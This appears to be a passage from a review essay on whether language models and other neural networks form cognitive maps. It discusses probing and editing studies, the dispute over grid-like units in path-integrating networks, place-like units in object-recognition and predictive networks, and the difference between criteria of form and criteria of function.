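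Only 12% to 18% of the features that the team linked to spatial information were shared between tasks. The team concludes that the models' spatial codes are fragmented, whereas a biological cognitive map supports many kinds of spatial calculation. But each task had its own prompt, so the study did not test whether a model can use one map for two purposes. The team also searched for each task's features at the layer where probes worked best for that task, and comparing features from different layers could make the overlap look smaller than it is.

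The codes were clearest in the middle layers and faded towards the last ones. The team interprets this as a failure to carry spatial information through to the answer. But the small grid-walking transformers also converted positions into predictions in their later layers, and they predicted about as well as possible, so the fading is weak evidence of a failure.

The edits are more informative. In the third task, replacing activations in the middle layers with those for a different position shifted the answers towards that position. Removing the most important spatial features also reduced accuracy, including in the task about facing direction, though that result is hard to interpret because accuracy on that task was already close to chance.

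### Maps written out in reasoning text

A model that writes out its reasoning can also record a location in text, such as "pear: row 3, column 1", and use that line when generating any later token, as if the prompt had stated it. This written record can support new routes, but it is not an internal representation in the sense that a cognitive map requires. An and colleagues suggest that written reasoning may stabilise spatial information that would otherwise be lost, though they did not test this.

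Lepori and colleagues gave the rule task to four reasoning models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. Many did much better than the smaller models when the words were arranged in a line, but accuracy fell sharply on grids, even with walks of 1,500 words. Most of them could still predict the next word of a walk on a grid, so the difficulty was in using the layout for the rule task.

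To solve the task in writing, a model must recognise that the words form a grid, assign each word to a place, and apply the rule. The two Gemini models scored close to 100% when the prompt stated the coordinates, so they had almost no trouble applying the rule. They usually recognised the grid too. When Lepori and colleagues asked them to describe the structure behind a walk, most answers mentioned a grid of the right size, though the grading accepted such an answer even if it put the words in the wrong places. Telling the models the size of the grid improved their accuracy on the rule task but did not make it perfect. They therefore seem to have the most trouble assigning words to places.

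Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning often made it worse, but turning off reasoning entirely sometimes made Gemini 2.5 Flash much better, especially at predicting the next word on a line. Lepori and colleagues speculate that Flash then had to rely on its activations instead of faulty written steps. All four models now have successors, so these results may not describe current systems.

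Earlier tests looked only at the answers. In 2023, Ida Momennejad and colleagues gave eight language models, including GPT-4, a set of planning problems called CogEval. The problems, adapted from experiments on people, included shortcuts, detours and changes in rewards or connections. The models handled some simple layouts, but on others they invented connections or went in loops. These errors could come from an inaccurate map or from a failure to use an accurate one.

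When a model writes out its map, researchers can test whether the map is accurate and whether the model uses it, without examining the network's internals. They can compare the map with the true layout, then swap two words' coordinates partway through the reasoning and see whether the answer changes to match. If it doesn't, the model is getting its answer from something other than the written map.

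## Whether signs found in brains mean the same in networks

Place cells and grid cells come from animals that can find their way around. It is tempting to reason that brains with maps show a certain sign, that a network shows it too, and that the network therefore has a map. This does not follow logically, but the sign can still be good evidence. How good depends on how much more often it appears in networks with a map than in networks without one:

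odds of a map after finding the sign = odds before × P(sign | map) / P(sign | no map)

Suppose place-like units appear in 90% of networks with a map. If they also appear in 80% of networks without one, finding them multiplies the odds that a network has a map by only 1.1. If they appear in 9% of networks without one, the odds increase tenfold. Nobody has measured these percentages, but several studies suggest that signs often appear in networks without a map.

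### Grid-like units in networks that track position

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained networks to track position from movement, a task called path integration. Some units became active in grid-like patterns, while others resembled border cells or were active in parallel bands. In 2019, Sorscher and colleagues proposed a theory of when hexagonal grids should appear. Their networks had to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells of a particular shape, and the units' activity could not fall below zero, just as a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate. Together with Banino and colleagues' agent, these studies suggested that learning path integration produces grid cells.

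Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested this idea by training more than 11,000 networks. Each network received a starting position and a series of velocities in a simulated arena and had to report its position. The team counted a network as successful if its error was below 10 cm, and as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above a threshold for hexagonal symmetry. Most networks tracked position successfully, but few had any grid-like units. This was despite the team concentrating on settings close to those that had produced such units before.

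Whether a network developed grids depended on the format in which it had to report its position. Networks that reported coordinates did not develop them. Neither did networks that had to reproduce simple place fields, where activity peaks at one location and fades with distance. Grids appeared only when each simulated place field also had a ring of suppressed activity around it, which real place cells lack, and then only for a narrow range of shapes.

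Older models of grid cells explain why the ring matters. In these models, units excite their near neighbours and inhibit more distant ones. If excitation has strength α_E and width σ_E, and inhibition has strength α_I and width σ_I, the pattern that grows fastest along one dimension has a spacing of 2π/k, where

k² = 2 ln(α_I σ_I³ / α_E σ_E³) / (σ_I² − σ_E²)

For example, if excitation has a width of 10 cm, and inhibition is twice as wide and half as strong, the grid spacing is about 65 cm. Doubling both widths doubles the spacing to about 131 cm. Without inhibition, uniform activity grows fastest and no grid forms. Sorscher and colleagues showed that training a network to reproduce place-cell activity has a similar effect, where the shape of the simulated place fields replaces excitation and inhibition.

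The designers' choices therefore set the spacing. In Schaeffer and colleagues' networks, it grew with the width of the simulated place fields, and almost every network had only one spacing. An animal's grid cells have several spacings, and the vector calculation that Bush and colleagues describe requires them. The grids disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues made the simulated place cells more realistic by varying the widths of their fields and giving each cell several fields, but the networks tracked position just as well.

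Sorscher and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that grids appear when their theory predicts them and not otherwise. Schaeffer and colleagues had found no grids outside the range of place-field shapes that the theory allows, but most of their networks inside that range had none either. In one search of 1,086 runs, only one run beat the team's benchmark, and repeating it with two other random seeds gave poor results. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023), Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues maintain that path-integrating networks almost never learn grid-like tuning unless researchers add it by some other means. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) uses one such addition, a constraint that makes steps of equal length change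 the network's code by the same amount, whatever their direction.

The two sides disagree about how special the conditions must be for grids to appear. But even on Sorscher and colleagues' theory, path integration alone does not produce grids, and a network without grids can track position just as well. Grid-like units are therefore better evidence of what the designers trained a network to reproduce than of whether it has a map.

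Comparing whole populations of units with brain recordings does not avoid the problem. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss networks whose activity predicted recordings from a mouse's entorhinal cortex almost as well as another mouse's activity did, although such networks have few grid-like units. They suspect that the networks predicted the recordings well simply because their activity varied in more independent ways, which makes a statistical match easier to find. Their evidence is only a correlation across a small set of network designs.

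### Place-like units in networks that recognise objects

In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love (2024) looked for spatial cells in networks that had never been trained to navigate. They moved a simulated camera around a square area in a virtual laboratory, took 24 views at each of 289 locations, and fed the pictures to networks trained to recognise objects in photographs. Linear probes trained on 30% of the locations predicted the camera's position, heading and distance from the nearest wall at other locations with far less error than guessing. This worked even for networks with random weights.

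Many units met the neuroscience criteria for place, head-direction or border cells, and most of these met the criteria for more than one type. Luo and colleagues did not test for grid cells. They then left out the most place-like units and retrained the probe on the rest. The error in reading position hardly rose, and leaving out the same number of random units had a similar effect. Results for the other two types were similar. Luo and colleagues conclude that such cells are inevitable in any complex system and unnecessary for spatial cognition.

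The first conclusion matters for anyone studying networks, because if place-like units appear in a network with random weights, finding them in a trained network is very little evidence of a map. The second conclusion goes well beyond the experiment, because the networks never had to navigate and the team removed the units only from the probe's input. In the reviews published with *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, one reviewer argues that being able to read position from many weakly tuned units is unsurprising. A stronger test would be to remove the units from a network that navigates and check whether it can still do so.

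The reviewers also doubt that the units have much in common with real cells. When an experimenter moves a visual landmark, an animal's head-direction cells rotate together, including cells for directions facing away from it. Independent detectors of visual features would not rotate together. Real spatial cells also keep working in the dark. Luo and colleagues answered that they were proposing a null model that claims about special cell types should have to outperform, not a model of the brain.

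Fewer units in the null model count as spatial cells under stricter criteria. In a master's thesis, *From Sensory Input to Cognitive Maps*, von Ebers (2024) used the video game Minecraft to repeat the test on one of the networks. Von Ebers required place fields to be stable across visits and corrected an error in Luo and colleagues' code for identifying direction cells. Most units then fitted no cell type. In a larger and more complex environment, even fewer units fitted one, and almost all of those were place-like. A strict definition therefore makes a sign more informative, although some place-like units still appeared in a network that had only learned to recognise objects.

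### Place-like units from predicting the next view

In Gornet and Thomson's *Automated mapping of virtual environments with visual predictive coding* (2023), a network learned to predict the next image in first-person journeys through a Minecraft landscape with trees, a bridge and a cave. In their account, the network infers its position from the images so far, estimates the next position, and produces the view from there. In simplified form,

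P(next view | views so far) = Σ P(position | views so far) × P(next position | position) × P(next view | next position)

where the sum covers every pair of current and next positions. Probes could read locations and distances more accurately from this network than from one that only reconstructed single images. Many of its units were active mainly in one region of the landscape. Gornet and Thomson conclude that predicting views produces a cognitive map, but they warn that the place-like units could be an artefact of the simplified input.

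Von Ebers suggests a simpler explanation. Attention mixes information from earlier images into the current one, and several views of a landscape identify a location better than one view does. A probe could then find the location even if the network only transforms image features and never represents a position.

To test this, von Ebers first made the agent's movements more random. The network's image predictions got worse, but probes could still read the agent's location about as accurately as before. Von Ebers takes this as evidence against a map, because unpredictable movements should have made the location harder to read from a network that worked out each next position. The argument seems weak, since a network could also learn a layout from erratic journeys, as the taxi network with the best map did from random walks.

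A second experiment is more informative. Von Ebers gave the network an extra input with the agent's speed and turning, which improved both the image predictions and the probe's readings of location. Von Ebers then gave the network images from a single spot and a signal that the agent was moving forward. If the network were updating a position, the location read by the probe should have moved forward, but it did not. The test isn't conclusive, because the training data contained nothing like an agent that moves while its view stays the same, and even a network with a map might reasonably rely on the images over the motion signal.

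Hiding the most place-like units from a probe also reduced its performance no more than hiding random ones, at least in a small environment. Von Ebers concludes that the units are local image features "easily misidentified as true place cells". The taxi network usually updated its position correctly in a similar steering test, although von Ebers does not compare the two.

*A 3D Isovist World Model* (2026) makes a more modest claim about another network trained by prediction. This network predicts the shape of the open space around a viewer in real cities, and its activations encode which city the viewer is in. The paper claims only that such training can produce spatial structure that researchers can decode, and it explicitly disclaims any grid-cell mechanism. Gornet and Thomson's place-like units support a claim of about the same strength.

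### Maps without the signs

A missing sign would be evidence against a map only if networks with maps usually had that sign, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that grid cells meet several demands at once, including that their firing rates cannot be negative and that their code must distinguish a huge number of positions and allow errors to be corrected. In *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) similarly interpret grid cells as accurate codes for path integration under biological constraints. A transformer faces few of these constraints. The values in its residual stream can be negative, they contain no noise comparable to that of neurons, and standard training does not penalise energy use or long connections.

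A transformer can also spread a map across its units so that none of them looks like a spatial cell. Suppose two units encode the distance east, x, and the distance north, y. A second network could instead use

(x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2

The second pair of numbers contains the same information and preserves every distance between places, but each unit now tracks a diagonal. With hundreds of units mixed this way, the map could be unrecognisable to someone examining one unit at a time, but a linear probe would still read the position perfectly. Beckmann and colleagues found the taxi network's map by averaging and editing whole activation patterns, without looking for anything like a place cell or a grid cell.

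Alternatively, the network may not need a stored position, because it can calculate each route afresh from its input, as Baumgartner and colleagues' shortest-path networks apparently did. A transformer that lacks grid-like units may therefore have a map in another format or use a method that needs no map, and we cannot tell which from their absence.

Some of the brain's problems do have counterparts in networks. For example, weak position signals cause many of the taxi network's illegal moves. A code that corrected its own errors might make such moves rarer. An experiment could train a similar network with added noise and test whether its position code becomes more like that of grid cells.

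### What the signs mean in brains

The inference from brains to networks also assumes that we know what the signs mean in animals. *Are All Spatial Reference Frames Egocentric?* (2015) suggests that a place cell may signal only that the animal recognises a place ("I'm by the door"), not how two places are related ("The door is by the window"). According to Jeffery, the mammalian map is a mosaic of fragments that preserve distances and directions to varying degrees. If so, a network's patchy or inconsistent geometry may be no less map-like than the geometry of a rat's map.

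Experiments that interfere with the brain give some evidence of function. *Stellate Cells in the Medial Entorhinal Cortex Are Required for Spatial Learning* (2018) reports that inactivating stellate cells, which can have grid fields, impaired learning that depends on estimating location. However, these cells may only pass on an estimate calculated elsewhere. *Disentangling the Role of the MEC and LEC* (2017) reviews lesion studies that contradict one another about what the medial and lateral entorhinal cortex do.

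Guest and Martin (2025), in *Are Neurocognitive Representations ‘Small Cakes’?*, have a more basic objection. A map is useful only to someone who can read it, so a map in the brain needs a reader in the brain. If that reader has to be as intelligent as the animal, the explanation assumes the ability it was supposed to explain. They compare this to a cake recipe that lists a small cake among its ingredients, an image from the philosopher Fred Dretske.

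Guest and Martin argue that, in practice, the scientist both makes and reads the map. Researchers choose features of an environment, such as its landmarks, and look for brain activity that correlates with them. But such correlations are easy to find. The temperature and moisture of a brick in an outside wall correlate with the weather, and this does not show that the brick represents the weather. They conclude that "cognitive map" is currently little more than another name for the hippocampus or for abilities such as navigation, so it explains neither.

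The objection applies at least as well to a probe, since the researcher chooses its labels and trains it. Nobody appears to have published a reply, but the best available answer comes from interventions. Beckmann and colleagues' teleportation edits showed that later layers of the taxi network use the position code, whereas nothing in the wall uses the brick's temperature to forecast the weather. The later layers do fixed arithmetic and are far simpler than a taxi driver, so there is no endless series of intelligent readers.

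One of Luo and colleagues' reviewers cites similar evidence from mice. In a 2020 experiment by Robinson and colleagues, activating the place cells for a rewarded location led mice to behave as if they were there.

Editing a code can show that the network uses it without showing how the network produces it or computes with it, so the explanation is still incomplete. Guest and Martin would accept the term "cognitive map" if researchers specified these mechanisms. Beckmann and colleagues partly do this with evidence on how the taxi network updates its position and finds the direction to its destination. So the objection is serious for claims that rest on probes, cell types or pictures of activations, but much less so for claims backed by interventions.

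### Criteria of form and criteria of function

Most criteria for a cognitive map have two versions, one about the form of the neural activity and one about what the system can do with it.

| Criterion | Form | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Novel shortcuts | none | takes an efficient route for the first time |
| Vector coding | units tuned to the direction and distance of a goal | can set a course between any two remembered places |
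| Remapping | separate codes for separate contexts | reuses a known structure in a new setting |
| Successor structure | activity that resembles the matrix M | revalues places quickly when a reward moves |

Of the criteria of form, cell types carry over least well from brains to networks. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that a task may force any successful system to represent a variable such as position, but the system can distribute that variable across individual units in many ways. The geometry of a whole population should therefore be easier to compare between brains and networks. But geometry can appear even when the network uses no map. For example, grid pictures arise when a language model mixes each word with the previous one.

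These objections apply less to the criteria of function, which do not require a network's units to resemble neurons and which test what the system achieves rather than what a scientist can read from it. But success does not always require a map, as Bennett's simpler explanations for shortcuts show. A network with an accurate map can also fail, as the taxi network did on many detours because it lost track of its position. Researchers need evidence from inside the network to tell these cases apart.

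Signs borrowed from brains are most useful when they lead to a prediction about function. If certain units are a network's place cells, activating the ones for another location should make the agent move as if it were there. Before testing this, researchers should look for the same units in an untrained copy of the network and in one trained on an unrelated task. If the units are just as common in those networks, their resemblance to place cells is no reason to think that the original network has a map.
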